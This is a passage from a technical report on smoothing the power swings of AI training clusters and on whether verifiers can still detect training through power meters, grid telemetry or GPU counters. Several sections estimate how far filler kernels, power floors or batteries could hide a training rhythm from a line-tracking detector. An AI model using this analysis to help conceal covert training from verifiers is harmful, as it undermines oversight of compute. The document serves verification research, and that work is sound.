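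The thresholds also depend on the GPU model, driver, firmware and MPS settings, so Oracle calibrates them for each machine or type of hardware. In its published demonstration, power stayed fairly stable on a synthetic workload that alternates between busy and idle. That workload switches abruptly, which makes it easier to follow than a real training job whose kernels finish at different times. Oracle describes the slowdown as minimal but gives no number.

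### Meta leaves the filler on

Firefly and Oracle's method both use a program on the CPU that measures the GPU, decides what to do and sends a command. Each step takes time. Meta's always-on smoother avoids this loop because its own instructions on the GPU serve as the probe.

The smoother stops running on a streaming multiprocessor when its instructions there take longer than a limit that Ardestani and colleagues set in advance by calibration. A slower instruction has probably had to wait for one of training's instructions on the same tensor cores. Like Oracle's probe, the smoother can therefore detect this without a counter that separates the two processes. But Oracle's probe produces one result for the whole GPU, whereas Meta's smoother produces one for each streaming multiprocessor. If training has resumed on half of them, the smoother can stop there and keep drawing power on the rest.

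The lag at the end of a stall should be very short, since a tensor-core instruction takes far less than a millisecond and the decision is made on the same unit. Ardestani and colleagues do not report a reaction time. They measured an effect on application performance of less than 3%, compared with less than 5% for Firefly. The two teams used different hardware and jobs, so the figures do not show which method is better.

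Meta's calibrated limit involves the same trade-off as Oracle's upper threshold. If the limit is too low, brief delays from other causes would make the smoother leave units that training isn't using, and power would dip. If it is too high, the smoother would stay on units that training needs.

Ardestani and colleagues also do not explain how the smoother returns to a unit it has left. It must return in every iteration, because training uses most of the units during computation and frees them in the next stall. The smoother leaves a unit when its instructions there run slowly, but once it has left, it has no instructions there to time. It could return after a fixed delay and test the unit again, much as Firefly checks the counters. The length of the delay would then determine how much of each stall goes unfilled.

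## How flat does the power become, and how does filler compare with hardware?

A filler that draws less power than training does makes each dip in power shallower but doesn't remove it, even if the filler starts and stops on time. Firefly reaches the highest power of the published fillers, up to 100% of TDP. Choukse and colleagues report that figure and a slowdown of less than 5%, but they do not name the job or the number of GPUs behind either, and they print no power trace of Firefly running.

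### What the software teams measured

In the largest test, Ardestani and colleagues at Meta ran their always-on smoother on a training cluster that spans a whole data centre region, or five buildings of about 30 MW each. They write that the power pulses from training were "completely mitigated".

That result is hard to reconcile with the smoother's power of nearly 800 W per GPU. If every GPU fell from Meta's limit of 1,020 W to 800 W during a stall, the power of a job on all 83,000 GPUs would still swing by about 18 MW. The actual swing is probably smaller, because memory and network traffic during the exchange add to the smoother's power and training does not always run at the limit. But Ardestani and colleagues give no figure for the remaining swing.

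How flat a power trace looks also depends on how often the meter takes a reading. Meta's standard rack telemetry averages power over one second, which cancels a 1 Hz swing and all its harmonics, so a job that repeats exactly once a second would look flat with or without a smoother. Meta's engineers saw pulses before they switched the smoother on, so either those pulses were slower than 1 Hz or a faster sensor recorded them. Their account does not include a sampling rate.

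Oracle says it could quickly validate its method against real training jobs, but the only smoothed power trace it publishes comes from its synthetic workload. It gives no figure for a cluster or its fleet.

None of the three teams publishes a spectrum of the power draw before and after filling, which a utility would need if it limits fluctuations at particular frequencies. A trace plotted over several minutes would hardly show the narrow notches left when filler starts late. An engineer would have to sample the power at the building's supply more than 40 times per second to check the range from 0.1 to 20 Hz that Choukse and colleagues give as an example. The teams also don't report how much extra energy their fillers used or the size of the remaining swing in megawatts.

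### The GB200's built-in smoothing

NVIDIA and Microsoft moved the same idea into the GPU itself. Choukse and colleagues describe a power smoothing feature that the two companies developed together and introduced in the GB200. *Power and Thermals*, a chapter of NVIDIA's tuning guide for GB200 systems, says the feature is needed because jobs that start and stop together cause failures at the utility, in transformers and in the data centre's backup power supplies.

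The GPU's own power controller reads hardware counters and keeps power draw up when activity falls, so the feature needs no second process, MPS or CPU monitoring program. Choukse and colleagues say it can engage and disengage with very little delay, but they don't give a time.

The operator controls it through a profile with four main settings:

- The ramp-up rate, in watts per second, limits how fast the GPU's power may rise.
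- The ramp-down rate limits how fast it may fall.
- The power floor is the lowest power the GPU may draw while a job is running, as a percentage of its maximum.
- The stop delay, in milliseconds, is how long the GPU stays at the floor without any work before it starts to ramp down.

Operators can set the ramp-up and ramp-down rates to match the utility's limits. If a utility allows a load to change by 10% of its rated power per second, both rates on a 1,200 W GPU would be 120 W per second, and the GPU would take ten seconds to go from zero to full power.

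The stop delay has to be longer than the job's ordinary stalls. With a delay of 200 ms and stalls of 300 ms, the GPU would start to ramp down in every iteration, and training would resume under the ramp-up limit. A longer delay avoids this but keeps the GPU burning power after the job ends. Choukse and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between performance and energy.

Because the feature is built into the GPU, a cloud provider can program the profile from outside the customer's virtual machine, without the customer's help. Developers can also program it from inside. According to NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, changing the profile through NVIDIA's management library requires administrator rights. An administrator can also override individual settings of the active profile.

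NVIDIA's documentation lists a second power floor, which applies while the GPU is working. The controller keeps a moving average of the GPU's power and switches to the main floor when that average drops to within a set margin of the second floor. If the operator sets the second floor lower than the main one, the GPU burns little extra power during brief dips and more only when a dip lasts. That would suit racks whose power supplies can absorb brief dips by themselves.

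### What the tests showed

Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on a GB200 with a square-wave workload, which switched all the GPUs between high and low power. They set the floor at 65% of TDP, or 780 W for a GPU with a TDP of 1,200 W. Their trace shows the ramp up, the steady phase with power held at or above the floor, the stop delay after the work ended and the ramp down. The settings worked as intended on the hardware, but a 65% floor doesn't make the load flat, because a GPU's power can still swing between 65% and 100% of TDP.

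To see the effect on real training, they ran the production trace from racks of H100 GPUs through Microsoft's power simulator, StratoSim, with a floor of 90% of TDP. The smoothed job used 10.5% more energy. For a 30 MW cluster at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra energy would cost about $2.8 million a year. The overhead would differ for other traces because it depends on how long and how deep a job's stalls are, as explained in a later section. The simulation also applied the GB200's smoothing feature to the power pattern of an older GPU that lacks it.

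Unlike a late filler, a power floor reduces the disturbance at every frequency by the same factor. In the job on 50,000 GPUs, each GPU's power falls from 700 W to 140 W. A 90% floor would stop the fall at 630 W, shrinking the total swing from 28 MW to 3.5 MW, a factor of eight. The dips would keep their length and shape, so the wave at each frequency would also shrink by a factor of eight, from 14 MW to 1.8 MW at 1 Hz and from 1.8 MW to 0.2 MW at 3 Hz. These figures assume that the floor engages instantly and that the GPU never exceeds TDP.

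In practice, GPUs do briefly exceed TDP. NVIDIA calls the limit on these peaks the electrical design power, and on the GB200 the operator can't set it below 1.1 times TDP. The floor, for its part, can't go above 90% of TDP. Between the two remains a range that the feature cannot close:

1.1 × TDP − 0.9 × TDP = 0.2 × TDP

With GPU smoothing, the GPUs still need a power range of at least 20%, which is 240 W for a 1,200 W GPU. Choukse and colleagues apply this figure to a job that draws 100 MW under a utility limit of 10 MW on short-term fluctuations. The limit allows a range of 10%, so GPU smoothing alone can't meet it.

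Two simplifications in the example make the problem look worse. First, it treats all of the job's power as GPU power, whereas Ardestani and colleagues put the GPUs' share of rack power at somewhat over 70%. With a share of 70%, the 20% range amounts to 14 MW, still over the limit. Second, the example counts the brief peaks above TDP in full. Choukse and colleagues note elsewhere that the rack's power supplies usually keep these peaks from reaching the rest of the building, depending on the design. If they do, only the range between 90% and 100% of TDP remains, which is 7 MW with the same 70% share and would be within the utility's limit.

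When the hardware can't meet the limit on its own, Choukse and colleagues suggest also running a filler like Firefly. Firefly can raise the power from the 90% floor to 100% of TDP, so the only remaining variation is the peaks above that level.

The researchers do not publish a slowdown for the GB200's power-smoothing feature. They rate its performance as medium, the same as software, while Microsoft's blog post about the work describes the performance impact as negligible. They clearly prefer the hardware for reliability, because a fault in a separate filler process can no longer bring down the training job.

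### How long the hardware lasts

The circuitry behind the GB200's feature wears out with use. The GPU therefore has a built-in counter, and NVIDIA's command-line tool displays the percentage of the circuitry's life that remains. (A later section considers this counter as evidence of how an operator has used a GPU.)

Choukse and colleagues consider the smoothing feature's expected lifespan reasonable compared with the five years that operators typically keep a GPU, but add that only real use in training jobs will show how durable it is. Oracle estimates that the feature will last one to two years, depending on usage, and concludes that it is not a practical long-term solution. On Oracle's estimate, a GPU kept for five years would have no smoothing for three or four of them.

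Neither side publishes measurements, and each has a reason to favor its own position, since Microsoft helped develop the feature and Oracle was presenting a software alternative. They may also disagree partly because they assume different patterns of use. Wear depends on how often the feature engages and how much extra energy it uses, so a GPU that trains around the clock at a 90% floor would use up its allowance much sooner than one that mostly serves inference and needs smoothing only occasionally. If Oracle is right about heavy use, the feature wears out fastest in the clusters that need it most, and their operators would have to return to software or buy energy storage.

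### Storing energy instead of burning it

Filler kernels and the GB200's power floor both flatten the load by wasting power during each stall. Energy storage instead charges during the stall and returns the energy when computation resumes, so the load settles at a lower level. Suppose a GPU draws 1,200 W for 700 ms and 240 W for 300 ms of every second. A perfect filler would raise its draw to a constant 1,200 W, while perfect storage would hold the draw from the grid at the average, 912 W.

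Filler raises the electricity bill and also limits how many GPUs a data centre can run. Ardestani and colleagues describe power, rather than chips, as the main constraint on new AI data centres. In the example, a building with a fixed grid connection could power about 30% more GPUs with storage than with filler.

NVIDIA added energy storage to the power supplies of its GB300 racks, the successor to the GB200, and planned to offer the same units for GB200 racks. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, capacitors take up about half of the new power supply's volume and store 65 joules (J) per GPU. NVIDIA tested the old and new power supplies by taking measurements on a power shelf in a GB200 rack while training a version of its Megatron language model. The new ones lowered peak grid demand by 30% and removed most of the fast fluctuations.

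The test covered a single rack, and NVIDIA doesn't give the length of the iterations, which affects how much energy the storage must absorb. In the example above, it would have to absorb about 200 J per GPU, the difference between 912 W and 240 W for 0.3 seconds. The capacitors hold a third of that. If they had to fully offset a 960 W drop, they would fill up in 68 ms, which is consistent with the estimate by Jensen and colleagues that they cover dips of up to about 60 ms.

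The GB300 still burns power, but only during events too long for its capacitors to smooth. At the start of a job, a cap on GPU power rises gradually. At the end, when the running average of a GPU's power has fallen to idle levels, the driver switches on a power burner in the GPU, which is in effect a hardware filler. The burner holds the power constant for a while in case the work resumes, then tapers it off.

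EasyRider, the rack power system that Jensen and colleagues built at Stanford, uses batteries for these longer events. When the rack's power suddenly drops by an amount Δ*P*, the battery starts to charge at that rate, so the grid at first notices no change. The charging power then decays:

*P*(*t*) = Δ*P* × e^(−β*t*)

Here β is the fastest change in power that the utility permits, as a fraction of the rack's rated power per second. With the paper's value of 0.1, grid power completes 63% of the change after 10 seconds and 95% after 30. The change is steepest at the start, when its rate is β × Δ*P*, so even a drop from full power to zero stays within the limit.

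The same rule reduces repeating swings. At frequencies well above β/2π (about 0.016 Hz), the battery multiplies a wave's amplitude by the ratio of 0.016 Hz to the wave's frequency, so a 1 Hz wave shrinks by a factor of 63. For the job on 50,000 GPUs, this would reduce the 14 MW wave to 0.2 MW, which is close to the 0.3 MW left by an ideal filler with a 5 ms lag and far below the 1.8 MW left by a 90% floor. A passive filter of capacitors and inductors also weakens swings above about 4 Hz.

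Jensen and colleagues tested a 10 kW prototype, whereas modern AI racks can draw more than 100 kW. They replayed the H100 trace that Choukse and colleagues published, and power profiles they recorded themselves while training a small language model on two Titan X GPUs. The prototype never changed its draw by more than 10% of its rating per second, and it kept every frequency component above 2 Hz below the limit they chose. They published the spectrum before and after smoothing, which the filler results lack, but the measurements came from a laboratory bench, not a data centre.

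They also compared EasyRider with their own software filler on the Titan X workload and found that EasyRider used 19% less energy. They attribute this largely to the filler's warm-up period, which lasted about 41 seconds. In a run of several weeks, the warm-up would hardly matter and the saving would depend on how much power the filler used during stalls, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to the saving on large clusters.

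Whether storage pays for itself also depends on how much electricity the alternative wastes. The prototype's parts cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt, which would come to $10.5 million for a 30 MW cluster. If the alternative wastes 5% of the electricity, storage saves about $1.3 million a year and takes eight years to recover its cost, longer than the GPUs will be in use. If the alternative wastes 10.5%, as in Microsoft's simulation, storage recovers its cost in under four years. Jensen and colleagues expect mass production and a smaller battery to lower the price. The calculation also leaves out the value of the extra GPUs that a lower peak makes room for.

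Frequent charging usually wears batteries out, but smoothing uses very little of the battery's capacity in each cycle. A battery like the prototype's can discharge at up to 2.4 times its capacity per hour, so it needs at least 4.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of capacity to deliver 10 kW. Smoothing a 10 kW step takes only about 0.03 kWh, less than 1% of that. Jensen and colleagues fed the currents from their controller into a model of battery ageing, which predicted that the battery would lose a fifth of its capacity in about 60 years on the H100 trace and about ten years on a trace with deeper and more frequent swings. Nobody has yet run such a battery for years under a training load.

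Slow drift in the charge level is a more immediate problem, because small losses and offsets add up until the battery is too full or too empty to absorb the next swing. In one experiment, the prototype had drifted to 62% after a few hours, and a small control program brought it back to 50% in about 20 minutes by issuing a tiny corrective current every five seconds. If this program fails, the smoothing continues for some time because it runs in hardware.

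Choukse and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues both favour putting storage in each rack over installing one large battery for the whole site. A site battery protects the grid but leaves the building's internal wiring exposed to the swings, and its failure would expose the whole load, whereas the failure of a rack unit exposes one rack. Central storage could not be any smaller either, because all the racks peak together in synchronous training. In either place, storage changes only the power drawn upstream of it. The GPUs still go idle in every stall, so a meter between the storage and the GPUs would still record the dips.

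### Combining the approaches

| | Filler kernels | GB200 power smoothing | Rack energy storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens in a stall | A program burns power | The GPU's power controller burns power | Capacitors or batteries charge |
| Flatness | Firefly reaches 100% of TDP; Meta's smoother nearly 800 W | A range of at least 20% of TDP remains, counting brief peaks | Depends on size; EasyRider cuts a 1 Hz wave by a factor of about 63 |
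| Slowdown of training | Under 5% (Firefly), under 3% (Meta) | No figure published | No added work on the GPU |
| Extra energy | No figure published for a cluster | 10.5% in simulation, at a 90% floor | Only losses in batteries and electronics |
| Main drawback | CPU overhead and, with MPS, shared failures | Circuitry wears out | Purchase cost and rack space |
| Strongest evidence | Meta's region-scale cluster | Test on GB200 hardware and simulation | One GB200 rack (NVIDIA), 10 kW prototype (EasyRider) |

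Choukse and colleagues recommend storage for the power swings within each iteration and GPU-level smoothing, in hardware or software, for the start and end of a job. They do so because the cost of storage depends on the most energy it must hold at once, while the cost of burning extra power depends on how often it happens.

If a job ends and each GPU's power has to fall evenly from 1,200 W over ten seconds, the ramp takes 6,000 J per GPU, about 90 times what the GB300's capacitors hold. Capacitors large enough for this would be expensive and would sit unused for almost the whole run. Burning the same energy on 50,000 GPUs takes 83 kWh, about $8 worth of electricity. Capacitors are the better choice in ordinary training, where filling a 300 ms stall from 240 W to 1,200 W burns 288 J per GPU. A filler therefore burns as much energy every 21 iterations as the whole ramp at the end of the job,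 and it does so throughout the run. Using the GB200's circuitry only for occasional ramps should also make it last longer.

The division is less clear-cut with batteries, which can hold enough energy for the ramps too, so Jensen and colleagues use EasyRider for both. They object to any design in which software has to trigger the storage, because rack telemetry reacts too slowly and a software fault could leave the load unprotected. The combination that Choukse and colleagues propose, however, requires the storage and the GPUs to exchange information about the state of charge, so that the GPUs can start burning power when the storage is full.

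## Does filler remove the training rhythm from a facility's power meter?

A filler kernel uses its extra power inside the GPU, so a meter on the rack's supply measures the same filled load as a meter on the building's. Either meter can detect only the dips that the filler leaves unfilled. Batteries and capacitors hide the dips only from meters upstream of them, so a verifier can recover the rhythm by moving the meter closer to the chips.

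Only one published test addresses this question directly. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a detector flagged every training run that used filler, even when the filler filled the power dips completely. The result for complete filling probably depends heavily on how the simulation varies power between iterations, and nobody has repeated the test on a real data centre.

### The simulated data centre

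Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they generated power traces from a mathematical model. They took the training part of the model from Ko and Zhu, including the range of cadences, the average dip of 30% and the random variation in the length of each iteration. In this model, the high and low power levels also shift by about 5% of the job's peak from one iteration to the next.

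The simulation also includes a slow drift of the cadence, because hardware problems can slow a real run for minutes or hours. A deviation lasts roughly 50 iterations, and its typical size ranges from zero to 1.5 Hz across the tests.

The simulated building gives 90% of its computing power to one training job. The rest goes to four smaller training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt an existing model to a narrower task. In the comparison building, an inference service replaces the large job and the eight small jobs keep running. The detector therefore has to distinguish a large training job from inference while both buildings show faint training rhythms.

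Ko and Zhu offer no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own. An inference service works on many requests at once and adds or removes some at every step, so its power fluctuates with no single frequency. They represent this as random noise spread evenly between 0.1 and 4 Hz, plus short bursts of power when the service processes new prompts. They deliberately made the noise large, at 40% of peak power, to match a single server. The fluctuations of many independent servers would partly cancel.

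The simulated inference puts more power into the searched frequencies than training does, but spreads it out, while training concentrates its power in a narrow line at the cadence. The strength of the inference noise makes this line harder to find, but its even spread makes it easier, since nothing in the inference trace resembles a line. Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their inference model against measured traces.

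### Following a line that drifts

If the training rhythm drifts, a single spectrum of a five-minute power trace spreads it across many frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a line tracker, a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow faint tones whose pitch changes slowly.

The tracker first cuts the trace into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. Every spectrum has 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, each 0.0625 Hz wide. It then measures how far each bin stands out in its own spectrum:

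*L*(*k*, *j*) = ln *S*(*k*, *j*) − ln *M*(*j*)

*S*(*k*, *j*) is the power in bin *k* of spectrum *j*, and *M*(*j*) is the median power of the 23 bins in that spectrum. A bin with eight times the median power has a contrast *L* of 2.1. The tracker uses the ratio of *S* to *M*, so slow changes in the building's total power do not affect it.

Finally, the tracker searches for the best path through the 36 spectra, choosing one bin in each. The path collects the contrast of every bin it visits and pays a penalty whenever it changes frequency. Its score is

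*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − λ Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

Here *N* is the number of spectra, *k*ⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in spectrum *j*, and λ is the penalty for moving by one bin, which they set to 1. The maximum is over all possible paths. A path can follow a drifting line by moving one bin every eight seconds, if the line is strong enough to outweigh the penalties. Noise contains no such line, so penalties cancel much of the contrast that a path gains by following noise peaks.

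Even noise gives a positive score, because the best path picks bins that happen to have high power. In one example the inference building scored 0.73, meaning its path averaged about twice the median power. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of simulated inference traces exceed it, which put it near 0.91, or about 2.5 times the median.

The tracker detected every undisguised training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A conventional test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. A second fixed-frequency test, which works only when the rhythm is almost perfectly regular, never detected more than 3%.

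A near-optimal test that knows the average spectra of both kinds of building caught every run, so the tracker misses at most four runs in a hundred that a better detector could find. These rates come from 200 simulated traces of each kind. A 1% false-alarm rate allows only two false alarms among the 200 inference traces, so the threshold is fairly uncertain.

### What the meter has to do

The tracker needs only two meter readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%, and at one reading every two seconds it fell to chance.

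The limit on averaging follows from a short formula. A meter that averages over τ seconds multiplies a wave of frequency *f* by

|sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ)|

With half-second averages, the meter keeps 64% of a 1 Hz wave and 30% of a 1.5 Hz wave. With one-second averages, every reading covers a whole cycle of the 1 Hz wave, so the wave disappears. The detection rate was still 94% with half-second averages, but it was 32% with one-second averages, even at 20 readings per second.

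Two readings per second are enough only because sampling at that rate makes a wave above 1 Hz appear at a lower frequency. A cadence of 1.2 Hz, for example, shows up at 0.8 Hz, where the tracker finds it. Many instruments filter out these aliases, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole search band.

The rhythm must also pass through the wiring and equipment between the chips and the meter to be detected. When Kimpson and colleagues removed half of the wave near the cadence, the tracker's detection barely fell. When they removed 90% or more around 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

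Ardestani and colleagues describe rack telemetry that records one-second averages. It doesn't meet these requirements, so a flat line in it isn't evidence that a rhythm near 1 Hz is gone.

### Filling the dips

The experiment closest to a filler kernel raises the power during each simulated communication stall by an amount set by a fill fraction φ. At φ = 0 the dip keeps its full depth, at 0.5 it is half as deep, and at 1 the power during the stall equals the power during the computation before it. The fixed-frequency tests missed a large share of runs at the higher values of φ. The tracker detected every run at every value tested, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

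Kimpson and colleagues also tested seven other kinds of disguise. The tracker caught at least 95% of runs in all but three of the settings. Only one disguise hid most five-minute observations, and in small experiments it raised the computing needed for the same training result by 93% or more.

If filler closes a share φ of the dip, the wave at the cadence shrinks to (1 − φ) of its height and its power falls to (1 − φ)². Closing half of the dip leaves a quarter of the power, which lowers the contrast *L* by 1.4. Closing 90% leaves a hundredth of the power and lowers *L* by 4.6. Without filler, the line is far enough above its surroundings to remain visible after a large reduction in power.

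The alarms under complete filling are harder to explain, since no dip remains. Kimpson and colleagues give no reason for them, but the settings in their appendix suggest one. The simulation raises power during each stall to the level of that iteration's computing phase, and these levels differ by about 5% of peak from one iteration to the next. The power of a completely filled job therefore still changes in uneven steps, one per iteration.

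A staircase of this kind has no line at the cadence. If the height of each step is independent of the others and each lasts *T* seconds, the power at frequency *f* is proportional to

[sin(π*fT*) / (π*fT*)]²

This is largest at low frequencies and falls to zero at 1/*T*, the cadence. Variation in step length raises it somewhat there but doesn't change the overall slope. With the simulation's settings, the power at 0.3 Hz, the bottom of the search band, is about 5 to 20 times the band's median, depending on the cadence. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.6 and 3.0, well above the threshold of 0.91.

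If this estimate is right, the tracker's path runs along the bottom edge of the band, where the staircase is strongest. The alarm then goes off mainly because the threshold comes from inference noise that is equally strong at all frequencies in the band, rather than because a rhythm survives. An inference service whose power varied more slowly than the simulated one would have a similar slope and could set off the same alarm. Kimpson and colleagues could settle this by plotting the tracker's path for the filled runs, since they have the simulated traces. They recommend that a real verifier set the threshold from traces of the monitored building taken when no training is running, which should reduce this kind of error.

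The overhead measured in this test doesn't represent that of a filler like Firefly or Meta's smoother. Kimpson and colleagues used a single A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. A lone GPU has no communication stalls to fill, so they inserted idle time of varying length after each training step and filled it with short bursts of matrix multiplication. The measured slowdown includes the inserted idle time, so they report it only as an upper limit. Microsoft's and Meta's teams report slowdowns of under 5% and under 3%, respectively, which are a better guide because real filler runs in stalls that already exist.

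### How small a wave can hide in a flat trace?

Ardestani and colleagues base their claim that their smoother completely removed the training pulses on a plot of power over time. They designed the smoother to reduce the swings to a safe level, which doesn't require removing every trace of them. A wave too small to see on a plot can still stand out in a spectrum, so their claim and the simulation can both be right.

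Smoothing can be expected to leave such a remainder. Gupta and Kekatos (2026), in *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads*, point out that if smoothing equipment responds linearly to the load, a periodic load stays periodic at the same frequency. Smoothing then shrinks the spectral line but cannot move or erase it. In a simulation in *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026), a load with a 20 MW wave at 0.5 Hz still has a visible component near 0.5 Hz after smoothing under one of the storage controllers. Filler does not respond linearly, but it switches on and off with the training iterations, so whatever it leaves unfilled also repeats at the iteration frequency.

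Any training rhythm that filler leaves at each rack adds up across the building. Jensen and colleagues show that when racks run in step, the whole cluster's power spectrum has the same shape as one rack's, only larger. Independent noise grows only with the square root of the number of racks, so in a cluster of 1,000 racks a shared wave would stand about 32 times higher relative to that noise than it does at one rack. A wave too faint to make out at one rack may therefore be plain at the building's meter.

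The tracker's threshold gives a rough idea of how small a wave it could find. In the simulation, the main obstacle after filling is the staircase. At the middle of the search band its power is about 0.00018 per hertz, measured in units of the job's peak power squared and assuming one-second iterations. A wave of amplitude *a* has the power *a*²/2, which the jitter and the short pieces of trace spread over roughly 0.1 Hz. To reach 2.5 times the median, the wave needs

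*a*²/2 ÷ 0.1 = 2.5 × 0.00018

which gives an amplitude of about 1% of the job's peak power. The earlier example of a 50,000-GPU job, with a peak of 35 MW and one-second iterations, shows which remedies would bring the wave below that:

| Remedy | Remaining wave at 1 Hz | Share of the job's peak power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 MW | 40% |
| Filler that reacts in 100 ms | 5.5 MW | 16% |
| GPU power floor at 90% of TDP | 1.8 MW | 5% |
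| Filler that reacts in 5 ms | 0.3 MW | 0.8% |
| Batteries in the racks | 0.2 MW | 0.6% |

By this estimate, the tracker would still detect the training rhythm with a slow filler or a 90% power floor, while a fast filler that restores full power would reduce the rhythm to about the tracker's detection limit. With Meta's smoother, the gap between its nearly 800 W and the GPUs' 1,020 W limit would leave a wave of at most about 11% of the job's peak. The actual wave is probably smaller, but the tracker would detect it unless it were less than about a tenth of that size.

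The 1% figure depends on the assumption that the whole job's power jumps by 5% from one iteration to the next. Ko and Zhu chose 5% to fit published measurements, since data from large facilities are not public. Much of the variation in those measurements probably comes from individual GPUs. If 50,000 GPUs each varied by 5% independently, the variations would mostly cancel and the building's power would change by only about 0.02% per iteration. Some causes, such as a difficult batch of data, might affect all GPUs at once, but real jobs could still be much steadier than the simulated one.

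In a steadier job, without the uneven steps, complete filling would no longer produce the slope that probably sets off the tracker, but much weaker lines at the cadence would become detectable. Kimpson and colleagues assume meter noise of 0.5% of the reading. If that were the only noise, the 0.3 MW wave left by a 5 ms filler would stand more than 100 times above it. Cooling equipment and other jobs in the building would add noise, and detection would depend on how much of it falls near the cadence.

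Measurements could answer this, but none are public. Ko and Zhu report that their simulated traces resemble public power traces and match the experience of data centre engineers, but give no numerical comparison. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test the tracker on a real multi-GPU job with an external meter, but say they don't yet have the hardware. Nobody has run the tracker on a measured trace from a facility, with or without filler.

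### Periodic loads that imitate training

The tracker detects a repeating schedule, but other work besides training also repeats. To see how often other loads would cause false alarms, Kimpson and colleagues built three classifiers that used several features of the power trace, including the shape of the repeating waveform, rather than the tracker's score alone. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly.

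They then tested the classifiers on five simulated loads that did not train a model. The first performed all the steps of training but discarded each update, and the second calculated gradients but never applied them. The third was a repeating computation unrelated to AI. The fourth was a power controller that switched between two levels every few seconds, and the fifth was an inference service whose requests arrived in regular waves. Every classifier labeled all five as training in at least 97% of the traces.

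If two loads produce the same power trace, no analysis of that trace alone can tell them apart. The size of the swings doesn't help either, because power is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy each one takes, and a meter records only the product. For the same reason, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computing a building could have done.

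Some of these look-alikes occur in ordinary operation. On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that the card's power management produces whenever the load varies. In a large cluster it should be weaker relative to a training line, because the controllers of different cards aren't synchronized. Inference can also run in step, for instance when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight or dedicates a group of servers to reading prompts. A facility may also be allowed to run small training jobs, and the tracker would find their lines too.

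Gravitational-wave astronomers keep a catalogue of the spectral lines that their instruments produce and discard any candidate signal that matches one. A verifier could do the same for each data centre, but would need access to the building to compile the catalogue. The tracker would also be unable to detect training at any frequency in the catalogue.

Even without look-alikes, a 1% false-alarm rate adds up. A day contains 288 windows of five minutes, so a building that only ever ran inference would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one decision. For each window they calculate *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference windows that score at least as high, and convert it into a weight of evidence:

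*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

The verifier multiplies the weights of successive windows and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. For a building without a dominant training job, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 inference windows has a weight of about 35, and two in a row give a product of 1,250. A clear training line would therefore trigger the alarm after ten minutes.

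In 2,000 simulated days with inference in the dominant slot, the rule produced three false alarms, which is consistent with its guarantee. The guarantee assumes that a false alarm in one window doesn't make one in the next window more likely. But a batch job or a faulty cooling controller could produce a periodic load for weeks, so the evidence against an honest operator would keep growing.

### Watching from the grid

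A verifier or grid operator might also look for training from outside the facility, using measurements that utilities already collect. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in September for a training job that spans several sites, in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*. SCADA is the system grid operators use to monitor their substations, typically with one reading per second.

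Instead of looking for a line, they measure whether the loads at different substations move together. The method removes slow trends from each substation's readings and calculates how the rest varies jointly over the past 30 seconds. A Synchronization Index then gives the share of the total variation that a single common pattern accounts for. For *N* substations with equal variation and an average correlation ρ between them, the index is

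SI = (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

With three substations, the index is 0.33 if their loads are independent and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. An alarm goes off when the index has stayed far enough above its usual level for long enough.

The test used a detailed simulation of a standard 39-bus model of the New England grid, with three data centres of 200–250 MW. The simulated jobs repeat about every three seconds, which is slow enough for one-second readings to track. The alarm flagged 52% of the time windows that contained synchronized swings, with a false-alarm rate of 20.8%. It caught five of the 13 separate episodes. The eight it missed lasted three to eight seconds and were mostly weaker.

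Some of the difficulty comes from the simulated air conditioning, which runs on a 20-second cycle at all three sites. This shared cycle raised the usual value of the index from 0.33 to about 0.52. By the formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of 0.27 even when the training jobs are out of step.

These figures are weaker evidence that training can be detected than they appear. Chaudhary and colleagues labelled a window as synchronized when the correlation between any two sites exceeded 0.6. They calculated that correlation from the same data as the index, so the test compares two measures of the same thing. The study also includes no data centre that runs only inference, so it does not measure how often inference would raise an alarm.

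They did not test filler either, but the formula gives an estimate of its effect. If shared swings account for 60% of each site's variation and independent local changes account for the rest, the index is 0.73. Filler that closes three-quarters of each dip reduces the variance of the shared swings by a factor of 16, which lowers the correlation to about 0.09 and the index to 0.39, close to the value for independent loads. Such filler impairs the line tracker much less, because only noise near the cadence obscures the line, whereas the index includes local variation at every frequency that its readings can resolve.

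## What does filler leave in performance counters?

A power meter records only a GPU's total power, while the GPU's performance counters separately record how busy its compute units, memory and links are. A filler that holds total power steady should still change the balance between these readings, because dummy work uses the chip differently from training. None of the teams that built a filler has published counter readings from a training job, so most of the pattern described here is inferred from their designs and from NVIDIA's definitions of the counters.

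### What the GPU reports

| Source | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic management readings | Power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use, overall utilisation, traffic to the CPU, running processes | No measurable slowdown |
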